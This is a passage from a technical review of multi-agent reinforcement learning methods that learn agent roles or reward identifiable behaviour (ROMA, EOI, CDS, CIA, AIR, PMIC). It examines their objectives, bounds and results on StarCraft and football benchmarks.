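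The ablations fit the reading that $L_I$ smooths roles. Wang and colleagues found that adding $L_I$ alone made training more stable, for example on the map `10m_vs_11m`, but improved performance only slightly. For the original objective to be meaningful, the role would have to depend on the past through something other than the current observation. For example, the role encoder could receive the recurrent layer's hidden state.

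### The specialisation loss

The second loss starts from a rule for pairs: any two agents should either have similar roles or behave quite differently. To give agents $i$ and $j$ similar roles, ROMA could maximise $I(\rho_i; \tau_j)$, the information that one agent's trajectory carries about the other's role. Doing this for every pair would give all the agents the same role, so ROMA adds a network $d_\phi(\tau_i, \tau_j)$ that takes two trajectories and outputs how dissimilar they are. With $D$ as the matrix of these values, the problem is

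$$\text{minimise } \|D\|_{2,0} \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(\rho_i^t; \tau_j^{t-1} \mid o_j^t) + d_\phi(\tau_i^{t-1}, \tau_j^{t-1}) > U \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

Wang and colleagues describe $\|D\|_{2,0}$ as the number of non-zero entries in $D$. Every pair must reach the threshold $U$ through shared information, dissimilarity, or some of both, and the minimisation keeps the number of dissimilar pairs low. ROMA rescales the information and the dissimilarity separately to between 0 and 1, by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range, and sets $U$ to 1.

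Counting non-zero entries gives no gradient, so ROMA replaces the count with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. It also turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$\|D\|_F - \sum_{i \neq j} \min\big\{I(\rho_i^t; \tau_j^{t-1} \mid o_j^t) + d_\phi(\tau_i^{t-1}, \tau_j^{t-1}),\; U\big\}.$$

Once a pair reaches $U$, the minimum stops rewarding it for going further.

A team of four agents, which has twelve ordered pairs, illustrates what this objective favours. Suppose that, before any rescaling, the information is 1 for two agents with the same role and 0 otherwise, and that $d_\phi$ brings the sum to 1 for every pair.

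| Roles in the team | Objective without $d_\phi$ | Objective with $d_\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| One role for all four | −12 | −12 |
| Two roles, two agents each | −4 | −9.17 |
| Four different roles | 0 | −8.54 |

The dissimilarity network reduces the penalty for having two roles from 8 to 2.83, but a single role for everyone still gives the lowest value. The original constrained problem has the same solution, since a team with one role needs no dissimilar pairs. Any incentive for agents to take different roles must come from elsewhere, mainly the task reward, which influences the roles through the Q-learning error.

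The rescaling may also help. If ROMA applies it across pairs, the least informative pair gets a 0 and the most informative a 1, so a team can't score as though every pair shared a role. But the dissimilarities are then relative, so in a team of near-identical agents, the two that differ most would still get a 1.

The Frobenius norm also changes which sets of roles count as compact. If the twelve dissimilarities add up to 6, the norm is 1.73 when each is 0.5 and 2.45 when six are 1 and six are 0. Minimising the norm therefore favours a team where all agents differ somewhat, whereas minimising the number of non-zero entries favours one with clear groups.

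The role-learning loss does not directly reward agents for acting differently. It is computed on trajectories from recorded episodes, and it updates the role encoder, the trajectory encoder and the dissimilarity network, but not the role decoder. It can move two roles closer together and leave other pairs alone. Agents' behaviour changes only when Q-learning gives different roles different network weights.

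### An upper bound on the objective

The pairwise information is intractable, so ROMA replaces it with the trajectory encoder's prediction of agent $i$'s role from agent $j$'s history. The pairwise information isn't zero by construction, unlike the information in the identifiability loss. For example, agent $j$ may have seen agent $i$ turn left ten steps ago, which is evidence about what $i$ observes now and hence about its role.

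The replacement gives a lower bound on the information:

$$I(\rho_i^t; \tau_j^{t-1} \mid o_j^t) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(\rho_i^t \mid \tau_j^{t-1}, o_j^t)\big].$$

The mutual information enters ROMA's objective with a minus sign, so a lower bound on it gives an upper bound on the objective. ROMA minimises this upper bound. Wang and colleagues call their loss an upper bound in this sense, whereas CLUB is an upper bound on the mutual information itself.

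The inequality drops two terms, a KL divergence and the entropy $H(\rho_i^t \mid o_j^t)$. The KL divergence is never negative, but the entropy of a continuous variable can be. ROMA therefore keeps each variance of the role distribution at 0.1 or more. The entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance $s^2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e s^2)$, which is 0.27 nats at $s^2 = 0.1$ and negative only below about 0.059, so this minimum keeps the entropy positive.

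The bound holds only for the objective before rescaling. After rescaling, the true mutual information and its estimate each have their own minimum and range, so one no longer bounds the other. The final formula also uses $q$ where the derivation has $\log q$, which keeps the pairs in the same order but changes the distances between them.

In practice, the estimate is better understood as a measure of role similarity. All agents share one trajectory encoder, and the identifiability loss trains it to predict an agent's role from that agent's own history. Its output for agent $j$'s history is roughly $j$'s role distribution, so $q(\rho_i \mid \tau_j, o_j)$ is high when $i$'s role would be likely for $j$. With variances of 0.1, moving a role one unit from the mean lowers $\log q$ by 5 nats. A similarity measure is close to what the pairwise rule requires, although mutual information could also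 be high for two agents that reliably take opposite roles.

### Results on StarCraft maps

Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on six SMAC maps: one easy (`2s3z`), three hard (`5m_vs_6m`, `8m_vs_9m` and `10m_vs_11m`) and two super hard (`MMM2` and `27m_vs_30m`). They added three maps of their own with 10 to 15 agents, because SMAC was not designed to test large teams. Each experiment used five random seeds. ROMA's win rates were well above those of QMIX, MAVEN and three other methods, and its advantage was largest on maps with ten or more agents.

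MAVEN did worse than QMIX on most of these maps. Wang and colleagues suggest that exploration matters little when the fighting starts as soon as the units appear. The two maps where MAVEN clearly beat QMIX in its own paper are not among these nine, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

Two comparisons address simpler explanations for ROMA's advantage. ROMA beat a version of QMIX with two more layers and about as many parameters as it has, so the number of parameters doesn't account for the gain. QMIX with a separate network for each agent learned more slowly than QMIX with a shared one, so the gain doesn't come from giving each agent its own network either.

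The ablations cover `MMM2`, `10m_vs_11m` and one of the new maps, where ten Zerglings and five Banelings fight two Zealots and three Stalkers.

| Version of ROMA | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither loss | Worse than QMIX on two of the three maps, and no wins at all on `MMM2` |
| Identifiability loss only | Slightly better than neither loss, with more stable training |
| Specialisation loss only | A larger improvement than from the identifiability loss |
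| Both losses | Best |

The first row shows that generating weights from a role doesn't help by itself and can do harm, so the improvement comes from the losses. The specialisation loss matters more, although its formula mostly pulls roles together. This loss may help by putting agents into groups that learn from each other's experience, which is also the benefit Wang and colleagues hoped to get from roles.

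On `MMM2`, a Medivac (a unit that heals), two Marauders and seven Marines face a larger enemy force. The roles were random at the start of training. After 6 million steps the Medivac's role had separated from the others, and the team began to win. Between 6 and 10 million steps the Marines and Marauders also separated, and the win rate rose further. This timing alone doesn't establish that the separated roles caused the wins, but the version trained without the role losses never won.

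On this map, the learned dissimilarity averaged 0.96 between trajectories of different unit types and 0.08 between trajectories of the same type. This separation is cleaner than the Frobenius norm would favour, but it isn't independent evidence that the agents behave differently. The dissimilarity network has no external target and learns to output high values where the role similarity is low, so its values largely repeat the pattern of the roles. Units of different types also have different abilities, which makes them easier to tell apart than identical Marines.

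Maps with identical units are a harder test. In `10m_vs_11m`, ten Marines fight eleven. At the first step, the Marines' roles varied with their positions, which helped them form an arc around the enemy. By step 8, the roles depended on remaining health, and the healthiest Marine moved forward to draw fire while injured ones fell back and shot from a distance. In another battle, two Zealots advanced one at a time to set off the enemy's exploding Banelings while the rest of the team stayed away.

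These snapshots come from winning strategies. Any function of the observation will vary somewhat with position or health, so the more interesting result is that the roles came to depend on different features as the battle went on.

Later evidence about the benchmark weakens the case that such adaptation was necessary. The paper introducing *SMACv2*, a successor to SMAC, found that a policy that sees only the time step can win a non-trivial share of games on many of the original maps. ROMA's win rates also aren't directly comparable with later ones. According to a note about the released code, reproduced in the *ROMA* entry of kandi's software library catalogue, ROMA and its baselines ran on an old version of SMAC, and the latest version gives different results.

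### Two objections from a rival method

Jiang and Lu (2021), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, proposed a competing method, EOI, which rewards agents for being recognisable from their observations. They argue that ROMA's role decoder can collapse, outputting nearly the same weights for different roles, and that generating so many weights is inefficient. With 17 possible actions, for example, the last layer of the utility network has 64 × 17 = 1,088 weights before biases, which ROMA computes from three numbers through a hidden layer of 12 units.

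Neither of ROMA's two losses trains the decoder, so they can't prevent this collapse. Only the Q-learning error can make the decoder respond to the role. Wang and colleagues report that Marines with different roles moved differently, which suggests that the decoder did respond on their maps. However, their plots show the roles, not the weights the decoder generated, so they can't rule out a partial collapse. The poor results without the two losses are consistent with the complaint about inefficiency. *RODE*, a later role method, restricts each role to a subset of the actions, so agents with different roles have different options from the start.

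The other objection is that agents that start an episode with the same observation get similar roles, and therefore act alike just when they need to split up. Jiang and Lu give this as one reason ROMA learned more slowly than EOI with QMIX in a grid world where four agents start together. The comparison is confounded, because EOI's agents had separate networks and ROMA ran with its default settings, which Wang and colleagues had tuned on StarCraft.

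ROMA's results on `10m_vs_11m` partly answer this objection. Ten identical Marines received different roles at the very first step, so small differences in position can be enough to produce different roles. Even agents with the same observation can receive different roles, because each draws its own from a Gaussian whose standard deviation is at least 0.32 in every dimension. But the agents draw new roles at every step, so this randomness won't keep one of them on the long path of the four-room maze for twelve steps.

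It might make them take different first steps. After that their observations differ, and the role encoder could learn to keep their roles different. But neither loss rewards it for doing so, and if the first food the team finds is in the near room, Q-learning will train every role to go there. *R3DM* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which role-based methods fail to spread out two firefighting drones, and attributes it to inferring roles from the agents' past behaviour.

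## Making agents identifiable from their behaviour (EOI and CDS, 2020 to 2021)

ROMA computes an agent's role from its observations, so little stops two agents with similar observations from taking similar roles. EOI, which Jiang and Lu released in 2020, and CDS, from 2021, instead reward each agent for behaviour that reveals its index in the team, which always differs between agents. EOI is designed to recognise agents from single observations, while CDS uses whole trajectories. Li and colleagues designed the four-room maze to test CDS.

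### Rewarding an agent for being recognised

EOI adds one network to ordinary training, a classifier $p_\phi(i \mid o)$ that estimates the probability that observation $o$ came from agent $i$. Training then repeats four steps.

1. The algorithm stores every observation together with the index of the agent that made it.
2. The classifier trains on these pairs with the usual cross-entropy loss.
3. Each agent receives the reward $r + \alpha\, p_\phi(i \mid o_i)$, where $r$ is the team's reward and $p_\phi(i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct agent.
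4. Agents return to places where the classifier recognises them, and the new data makes the classifier more certain there.

Suppose agent 3 in the maze happens to take the upper path more often than its teammates, so that 40% of the observations from that path are its own and 20% come from each of the others. A well-fitted classifier then gives agent 3 a bonus of $0.4\alpha$ per step on that path and each teammate $0.2\alpha$. Because agent 3 has more incentive than the others to take the path, its share of the observations grows, which widens the gap between the bonuses.

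EOI is close to DIAYN with agents in place of skills, as Jiang and Lu acknowledge. One difference is that EOI rewards an agent with the classifier's probability itself, while DIAYN uses its logarithm. EOI's bonus therefore stays between 0 and $\alpha$, and a confident mistake by the classifier lowers the agent's reward only slightly. Because the bonus is never negative, it also gives agents an incentive to prolong an episode, which could matter in battles that end when one side wins.

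Jiang and Lu built EOI on MAAC and QMIX. In MAAC, each agent has its own critic (a network that estimates future reward), so EOI adds the bonus directly to that agent's reward. QMIX has only one team value, so EOI gives each agent a second value network that estimates its future bonuses from its observation and its list of utilities. EOI then adjusts the agent's utilities to raise this estimate, while the mixer continues to learn from the task reward alone. MAVEN also keeps its information term out of the Q-learning target, but EOI's second network estimates future bonuses, so an agent can learn to take an ordinary step now that leads somewhere distinctive later.

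### Two regularisers, and whether they add information

The loop amplifies differences between agents, so it needs some to start with. If all the agents begin with similar policies, the classifier gives each of them about the same probability for every observation, and the bonus favours no behaviour over another. EOI therefore adds two terms to the classifier's loss. The first, positive distance, pulls together the classifier's predictions for an observation and one from up to four steps earlier in the same agent's trajectory. If the classifier recognises an agent at one step, it can then learn to recognise it at nearby steps too.

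Jiang and Lu call the second term mutual information. Since the buffer holds equally many observations from each agent, $H(I)$ is constant, and raising

$$I(I;O) = H(I) - H(I \mid O)$$

means lowering $H(I \mid O)$. EOI does this by minimising the entropy of the classifier's own output. But $H(I \mid O)$ depends on where the agents go, and no change to the classifier's weights can alter it. The term lowers the entropy of the classifier's guesses, which is the same as $H(I \mid O)$ only if the classifier is calibrated. So its direct effect is on confidence.

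The classifier's confidence affects the bonus. For the four agents that each enter a favourite room 70% of the time, the average value of $p_\phi(i \mid o_i)$ when an agent enters a room is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.52$ with a calibrated classifier. With the overconfident classifier that puts 0.97 on its guess, the average is 0.68, so the bonus is higher even though the agents behave identically.

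In practice the distortion is smaller. Jiang and Lu gave the entropy term a weight of 0.1 in their small tasks, and at that weight alone the best-fitting classifier gives the most likely agent a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.70. If the agents are indistinguishable, it still gives each a probability of 0.25.

The term can add information indirectly, before the classifier has settled. An untrained classifier has arbitrary biases, such as slightly favouring agent 1 whenever the view shows the left path. The entropy term strengthens that bias and the bonus draws agent 1 to the left, which makes the classifier's guess correct. This is consistent with an experiment in a version of the maze where Jiang and Lu started all four agents from identical weights. EOI did considerably worse than before without the two terms, but about as well as before with them.

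They also found that the bonus settled at a higher level with the two terms than without them, which they interpreted as more distinct behaviour. Some of that rise may only reflect a more confident classifier. The task reward and the maps of where agents went are better evidence.

### Mazes, fires and larger teams

Jiang and Lu designed three small tasks in which the team receives its reward only at the last step. The agents had separate networks.

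| Task | Set-up | QMIX and MAAC | EOI with both regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Men (30 steps, 5 seeds) | Four agents start at the centre of a maze and eat dots in the rooms around it | Some agents compete for the same dots; with QMIX, three of the four go to one room | Each agent goes to a different room |
| Windy Maze (15 steps, 10 seeds) | Two agents start at the foot of a T-shaped maze with a dot at each end; at the top, wind pushes them right 40% of the time | Average reward of 1, from the easy right-hand dot | One agent learns to go left against the wind, and the average rises |
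| Firefighters (20 steps, 5 seeds) | Four agents start by one of two fires and share a tank with four units of water, which they can refill at rivers | Four fires put out, then no water | With MAAC, two agents pump water and two fight fires in different areas |

The failures in the third column occurred even with separate networks. Each agent could learn its own policy, but the nearest reward was the same for all of them. Without its regularisers, EOI improved results modestly in Pac-Men and little in Windy Maze, where the wind makes both agents' paths look alike.

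A harder version of Pac-Men rewards the team according to the room where it ate the fewest dots, so the team gets no reward until it has eaten dots in every room. QMIX learned slowly there, and EOI found the reward earlier than a version of DIAYN that treats each agent as a skill. In Firefighters, EDTI escaped the four-fire solution but ended below EOI. This is consistent with EDTI's design, which rewards curiosity and influence rather than a division of labour.

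In Pac-Men, a large $\alpha$ made agents favour being distinct over collecting dots. The conflict was worse in two larger tasks, a battle of 20 agents against 12 enemies and a football game of ten against ten, because being different did not always help. In these tasks Jiang and Lu lowered $\alpha$ steadily to zero during training, so that the agents ended up optimising only the task reward, whereas in the small tasks they kept it constant. The agents in both larger tasks shared a network and received their index as an input, and EOI still beat the baselines.

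Jiang and Lu note that the classifier cannot tell agents apart if they all receive the same full observation of the state, even if they act differently. They also note that if the observation contains the agent's index, the classifier can identify the agent from the index rather than from its behaviour. In the larger tasks, they avoided this by hiding the index from the classifier.

### Splitting the information in a trajectory

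CDS can detect differences in what agents do as well as in what they see. Its objective is $I(\tau; id)$, the information that an agent's whole trajectory carries about its identity. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of the first observation, then of each action given the past, then of each new observation given the past and the action. Writing both $p(\tau \mid id)$ and $p(\tau)$ this way splits the information into three parts:

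$$I(\tau; id) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(o_0 \mid id)}{p(o_0)} + \sum_t \log \frac{p(a_t \mid \tau_t, id)}{p(a_t \mid \tau_t)} + \sum_t \log \frac{p(o_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, id)}{p(o_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t)}\right].$$

| Part | When it is high | What CDS does with it |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | Agents start in different places | Ignores it, because no policy can change it |
| Action | After the same trajectory, different agents would do different things | Rewards differences between the agents' policies |
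| Next observation | After the same trajectory and action, different agents would see different things | Rewards observations that a model predicts better when it knows the index |

Li and colleagues turn each ratio in the last two parts into a reward for one step, after replacing the policy in the action part. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, two agents with the same highest-valued action have identical action probabilities, however much their values for the other actions differ. Like MAVEN, CDS therefore uses Boltzmann policies, which provide a graded reward before any agent's highest-valued action changes.

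Putting a Boltzmann policy in the numerator gives a lower bound on the information if the average is over the agents' real actions. CDS instead averages over the actions the Boltzmann policy would choose, so its reward is not a lower bound. The reward can be positive when two agents have the same highest-valued action, even though their real actions then reveal nothing about identity.

For the next-observation part, one network $q_\phi$ predicts the observation from the trajectory, the action and the index, and a second network $q_{\phi_2}$ predicts it without the index. The full intrinsic reward, averaged over agents, is

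$$r^{\text{int}} = \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{SoftMax}(\beta_1 Q(\cdot \mid \tau_t, id)) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \tau_t)\big) + \beta_1 \log q_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, id) - \log q_{\phi_2}(o_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t).$$

The weight $\beta_1$ has a side effect. The last two terms are equal to

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{q_\phi}{q_{\phi_2}} + (1 - \beta_1)\big(-\log q_{\phi_2}\big),$$

where $-\log q_{\phi_2}$ is the surprise of the model that doesn't know the index. Only $\beta_1 = 1$ gives an estimate of the information, and Li and colleagues did not settle on 1 for any of their ten tasks. They used 0.5 in football and on two StarCraft maps, which adds a bonus for surprising observations. Elsewhere they used 2, which adds a penalty for them. Li and colleagues describe this as adjusting the balance between two entropies to suit the task, but it means that CDS encourages curiosity in some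 tasks and discourages it in others.

### The assumption that a trajectory says nothing about its owner

The action part also requires $p(a_t \mid \tau_t)$, the probability of an action when the agent's identity is unknown. It is an average of the agents' policies,

$$p(a_t \mid \tau_t) = \sum_{id} p(id \mid \tau_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid \tau_t, id),$$

weighted by how likely each agent is to have produced the trajectory. Li and colleagues set every weight to $1/n$. That is accurate at the start of training, when the agents behave alike, and becomes less accurate as CDS succeeds.

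Suppose the agents in the maze have learned to go to four different rooms. Halfway up the long path, the trajectory already shows that this is agent 3. Learning the index then adds nothing, so the true action information at that step is zero. The reward, however, compares agent 3 with an equally weighted mixture of what all four networks would do there. If each network would choose a different move with near certainty, agent 3 earns $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Over twelve such steps it can earn 24 bits, although a whole trajectory can reveal at most 2 bits about which of four agents produced it.

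Because this average approximates a marginal, any error in it raises the estimate. Li and colleagues point this out and note that their method needs a lower bound. In the next-observation part, error in $q_{\phi_2}$ raises the estimate and error in $q_\phi$ lowers it. The combined reward is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on $I(\tau; id)$, and it can rise without agents becoming easier to identify.

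Li and colleagues compared the equal weights with a network that learns $p(id \mid \tau_t)$ on the super hard StarCraft map `6h_vs_8z`. Performance was similar, but the equal weights gave a higher average and less variation between seeds. Li and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned network made training unstable. The equal weights may also help because they keep rewarding an agent for acting differently after its identity is clear, whereas an accurate reward would stop.

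A second test compared two forms of the next-observation term. The term can be rewritten as a guess about identity, $\log q(id \mid o_{t+1}, \tau_t, a_t) - \log q(id \mid \tau_t, a_t)$, which requires choosing among a few agents instead of predicting a continuous observation. This looks easier to learn, but predicting observations did noticeably better on the same map. Li and colleagues guess that the two separately trained predictors have a benefit like that of curiosity methods. *R3DM* later used a similar reward with a role vector in place of the agent index.

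### Shared values with small individual corrections

CDS adds its reward, with a weight $\beta$, to the team's reward in the Q-learning target. A fully shared network has trouble acting on such a reward, so Li and colleagues also changed the agents' networks. Each agent's utility is the sum of two parts:

$$Q_i(a_i \mid \tau_i) = Q^S(a_i \mid \tau_i) + Q_i^I(a_i \mid \tau_i).$$

All agents share $Q^S$, and each has its own $Q_i^I$. They also share the recurrent network that summarises the trajectory, so each agent's own part is a single layer. In football, with 19 actions and a summary of 64 numbers, that layer has 1,235 parameters per agent.

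An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of $Q_i^I$, discourages agents from using the individual part. This type of penalty tends to push small values to exactly zero, so agents are meant to agree about most actions and differ on a few important ones. In the maze, the individual part varied most relative to the shared part in the central room and along the paths. The shared part dominated in the outer rooms, where every agent has the same job of finding dots.

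CDS computes the team value with QPLEX, a value factorisation method. QPLEX can represent any team value for which the agents' separate best actions form the best joint action, a wider class than QMIX's monotonic mixer allows. According to the code page of Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), CDS can also improve QMIX and MAPPO (the multi-agent version of the policy-gradient method PPO). In the experiments below, MAVEN was built on QMIX and CDS on QPLEX, so comparing CDS with plain QPLEX is a fairer test of the effect of diversity.

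### Football and StarCraft

Li and colleagues compared CDS with QMIX, QPLEX, MAVEN and EOI, with five random seeds each. In football, they tested an attack by three players on one defender and a goalkeeper, a harder counterattack, and their own full-field version of the first task. The team received +100 at the end for winning and −1 otherwise. In the two half-field tasks, they added a rule that the attackers lost if they or the ball went back into their own half. This rule applied to all the methods and removes many pointless movements from the search. CDS did best on all three tasks.

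These scores don't transfer to other versions of the game. *TiKick* (2021), which trained football agents from recorded play, notes that CDS faced only three opponents in the hard counterattack, while TiKick's agents faced eleven.

Yu and colleagues later ran their own tests of CDS on six football tasks, using six seeds and a denser reward that also gives credit for progress before a goal. CDS scored far more often than QMIX on five of the six tasks. On the hard counterattack, CDS succeeded 58% of the time, QMIX 3%, and MAPPO, which has no diversity reward, 77%. On the corner-kick task, MAPPO succeeded 66% of the time, QMIX 16% and CDS only 4%. In these tests, switching to MAPPO helped at least as much as adding the diversity reward to Q-learning.

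On StarCraft, CDS beat every baseline on four super hard maps and roughly matched them on two hard ones, `5m_vs_6m` and `3s_vs_5z`. Li and colleagues suggest that diversity helps little in battles that require uniform behaviour. On `corridor`, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, one Zealot learned to leave the team and draw most of the enemies away, giving the others time to kill the rest. It died, and another Zealot took over as the decoy.

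Li and colleagues tuned the weight $\beta$ separately for the StarCraft maps, but ran the baselines with the settings from their original code. This gives CDS some advantage on maps where the baselines had not been tuned.

### How much comes from the architecture

The ablations remove one part of CDS at a time, on the hard counterattack and on `corridor`.

| Version of CDS | Hard counterattack (football) | `corridor` (StarCraft) |
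|---|---|---|
| No action reward | Smallest loss from removing any part of the reward | Smallest loss of all the ablations |
| Only the surprise bonus ($\beta_1 = 0$) | Noticeably worse | About the level of QPLEX |
| Individual parts with no L1 penalty | About the level of MAVEN | About the level of QPLEX |
| Fully shared network with the index as input | Worse than QPLEX | Acceptable |

The last two rows show that the information reward isn't enough on its own. In football, adding it to a fully shared network, without individual layers, did worse than plain QPLEX. With individual layers but no L1 penalty on them, most of the gain disappeared on both tasks. Removing any part of the reward also lowered the score in football, so the architecture doesn't account for the whole gain either. The gain evidently comes from the combination, and the L1 penalty, which makes agents more alike, is as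 important as the reward that makes them different.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) separately tested CDS with a fully shared network in *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*. This version won fewer games than QMIX on all six of their StarCraft maps. The gap was smallest on `corridor`, where Li and colleagues had found this version acceptable.

The action reward, which contains both the Boltzmann substitution and the equal-weights assumption, mattered least, which may be why a crude assumption did no harm. The next-observation reward mattered more, which is odd because the true mutual information behind it should often be small. Once an agent's path and action are known, its index helps little in predicting what it will see next, unless its teammates or abilities differ in a way the path doesn't show. The reward's benefit may come partly from the prediction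 errors that Li and colleagues compare to curiosity, although the second row of the table shows that surprise alone is not enough.

Tessera and colleagues tested how much diversity architecture alone can produce, without a diversity reward. Their method, HyperMARL, feeds a learned vector for each agent into a shared hyper-network, which generates that agent's policy weights. It averages the gradients from noisy observations for each agent before passing them into the hyper-network. This reduces the gradient conflict that makes agent indices ineffective. In a task where four agents must spread out, HyperMARL's agents became about as diverse as agents with separate networks and scored as well, while agents sharing a network with indices performed poorly.

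HyperMARL was competitive with six other methods across 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. The comparison did not include EOI or CDS, so it doesn't test whether adding an information reward would help. The result still shows that if the task rewards different behaviour early enough, agents may only need a network that lets them learn it. A reward for being identifiable is more useful in cases like the maze, where the task at first rewards all the agents for doing the same thing.

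### Identity in the credits

Liu and colleagues moved the identity objective from the agents' behaviour to the mixer. Their method, CIA (contrastive identity-aware learning), concerns each agent's credit,

$$x_t^k = \frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_k},$$

which measures how much the team value changes when agent $k$'s utility changes. During training, the error in the team value reaches an agent's utility multiplied by its credit, so an agent with a larger credit receives larger corrections.

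Liu and colleagues motivate CIA with a test on two StarCraft maps. They shuffled the order of the agents' utilities before the mixer at every training epoch, which destroys any link between an input position and a particular agent. QMIX won about as often as before and assigned similar credits. They conclude that QMIX's mixer largely ignores identity and that this limits diversity. The first conclusion follows from the test, but the second also needs CIA's results to support it, because identity might simply not matter on those maps.

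CIA collects each agent's credits over an episode into one vector and learns an identity vector of the same length for each agent. It trains with InfoNCE so that each identity vector scores higher with its own agent's credits than with a teammate's. InfoNCE's ceiling is not a restriction here, because with $n$ agents to choose from it equals the $\log n$ limit on identity information.

A variant reverses the direction of the matching and predicts which identity goes with each credit vector, which is ordinary classification. In code, the two versions differ by one transposed matrix. They did about equally well on the simpler maps, but the original was far better on `corridor` and `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, where the classification version also varied a lot between seeds.

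The table gives average win rates, in percent, over the last 500,000 training steps and five seeds.

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with CIA | QPLEX | QPLEX with CIA | EOI | CDS, fully shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `10m_vs_11m` | 89 | 95 | 80 | 82 | 92 | 73 |
| `2c_vs_64zg` | 91 | 95 | 83 | 88 | 92 | 58 |
| `7sz` | 33 | 29 | 49 | 58 | 34 | 15 |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 36 | 49 | 13 | 63 | 8 | 0 |
| `corridor` | 58 | 80 | 38 | 27 | 0 | 52 |
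| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 38 | 87 | 16 | 55 | 30 | 0 |

CIA improved the base method in ten of the twelve comparisons. The clearest gain is QMIX's on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, where the standard deviation with CIA was only 4 points. Many of the other gains are uncertain. For example, QMIX's 36% on `6h_vs_8z` has a standard deviation of 36 points. Liu and colleagues also chose CIA's weight from eight candidates separately for each map and base method.

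EOI matched QMIX on the three maps that aren't super hard but did worse on the three that are, with no wins on `corridor`. Its results in small mazes are evidently a poor predictor of its performance in large battles.

### Hiding identity as well as revealing it

Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *AIR*, use an identity classifier in both directions. The classifier $q(k \mid \tau, u)$ guesses which agent produced a trajectory $\tau$ followed by an action $u$. While collecting experience, agent $k$ then picks the action that maximises

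$$Q_k(\tau, u) - \alpha \log q(k \mid \tau, u).$$

AIR has no intrinsic reward, so the utilities still estimate only the task reward. The effect depends on the sign of $\alpha$. Suppose two actions have a utility of 1.0, and the classifier would recognise the agent with probability 0.8 after the first and 0.4 after the second.

| $\alpha$ | Score of the revealing action | Score of the disguising action | Choice |
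|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.46 | Disguising |
| −0.5 | 0.89 | 0.54 | Revealing |

With a negative $\alpha$, agents choose actions that set them apart from their teammates, as in EOI and CDS. Zhou and colleagues call this collective exploration. With a positive $\alpha$, each agent prefers actions that are untypical of it, which they call individual exploration. They justify the link between positive $\alpha$ and untypical actions by showing that the classifier is more likely to recognise an agent by an action its policy often takes. The proof ignores differences in how likely each agent is to make a given observation, so it holds only if all agents are equally likely to see the same things. When agents work in different places, the classifier can recognise them by location, and an action that makes an agent harder to recognise need not be one it rarely takes.

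AIR learns $\alpha$ during training. The derivation sets a minimum for how hard agents should be to recognise and uses $\alpha$ as the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, so $\alpha$ rises when agents become too recognisable and falls when they are harder to recognise than required. The derivation assumes $\alpha \geq 0$ because a multiplier of this type can't be negative. But collective exploration requires a negative $\alpha$, and on `corridor` the learned value turned negative after 2 million steps. The derivation therefore doesn't cover collective exploration.

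On `corridor`, training still followed the intended sequence. While $\alpha$ was positive, the agents spread over a much wider range of situations, with their trajectories mixed together. By 3.5 million steps, with $\alpha$ negative, the trajectories began close together and then separated by agent. Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping $\alpha$ always positive, or always negative so that agents were constantly pushed to be identifiable. Both versions did much worse than the full method on `MMM2` and `6h_vs_8z`.

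With five seeds on six hard and super hard StarCraft maps, AIR had the highest win rates on all but `corridor`, where RODE was slightly ahead. It also did well on three football tasks. The baselines included MAVEN but not EOI, CDS or CIA, so these results don't show how the identity methods compare.

AIR also beat the best win rates reported in the original *SMACv2* paper. Unit types and starting positions in SMACv2 are random, so agent 3 may control a different unit in each battle, and a fixed link between an agent's index and its behaviour has little value. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* criticises EOI and CDS more generally, because agents often need to change behaviour partway through an episode.

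## When more information makes a team worse (PMIC, 2022, and later methods that reduce information)

AIR makes agents easier or harder to recognise depending on the sign of one learned weight. PMIC (progressive mutual information collaboration) also raises mutual information in some cases and lowers it in others, but it chooses based on how well each episode went. Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CDS, published it in 2022. They object to most earlier methods because a team can coordinate perfectly on a mediocre plan, and a reward for coordination may keep it there.

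### The rescue game

The PMIC paper's example is Wildlife Rescue, a particle game in which two agents chase a tiger, a deer and a cat. An agent that reaches an animal can hold it briefly while its teammate catches up. Both agents receive the same reward, which comes only at the end of the episode and depends on what each of them has caught.

| | Agent 2: tiger | Agent 2: deer | Agent 2: cat | Agent 2: nothing |
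|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: tiger** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| **Agent 1: deer** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −30 |
| **Agent 1: cat** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: nothing** | −30 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent's teammate still picks an animal at random. Going for the tiger then earns −6.3 on average, the deer −5.7 and the cat 3.7, so both agents learn to catch the cat. From there they can improve by switching to the deer one at a time, which raises the reward from 5 to 6 and then to 7. They can't reach the tiger this way, because the first agent to switch would drop the reward from 7 to −30. If the teammate chooses only between tiger and deer, the tiger is the better choice only when the teammate picks it more than 47% of the time.

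As in the game with two conventions, a measure of correlation does not depend on these payoffs. Li and colleagues trained VM3-AC, which rewards predictable teammates, and SIC, which rewards use of a shared signal, with ten seeds each. Both methods settled on the deer or the cat more often than PMIC did, and earned less reward. Under the two methods' own information measures, catching the deer or the cat scored high, sometimes higher than catching the tiger.

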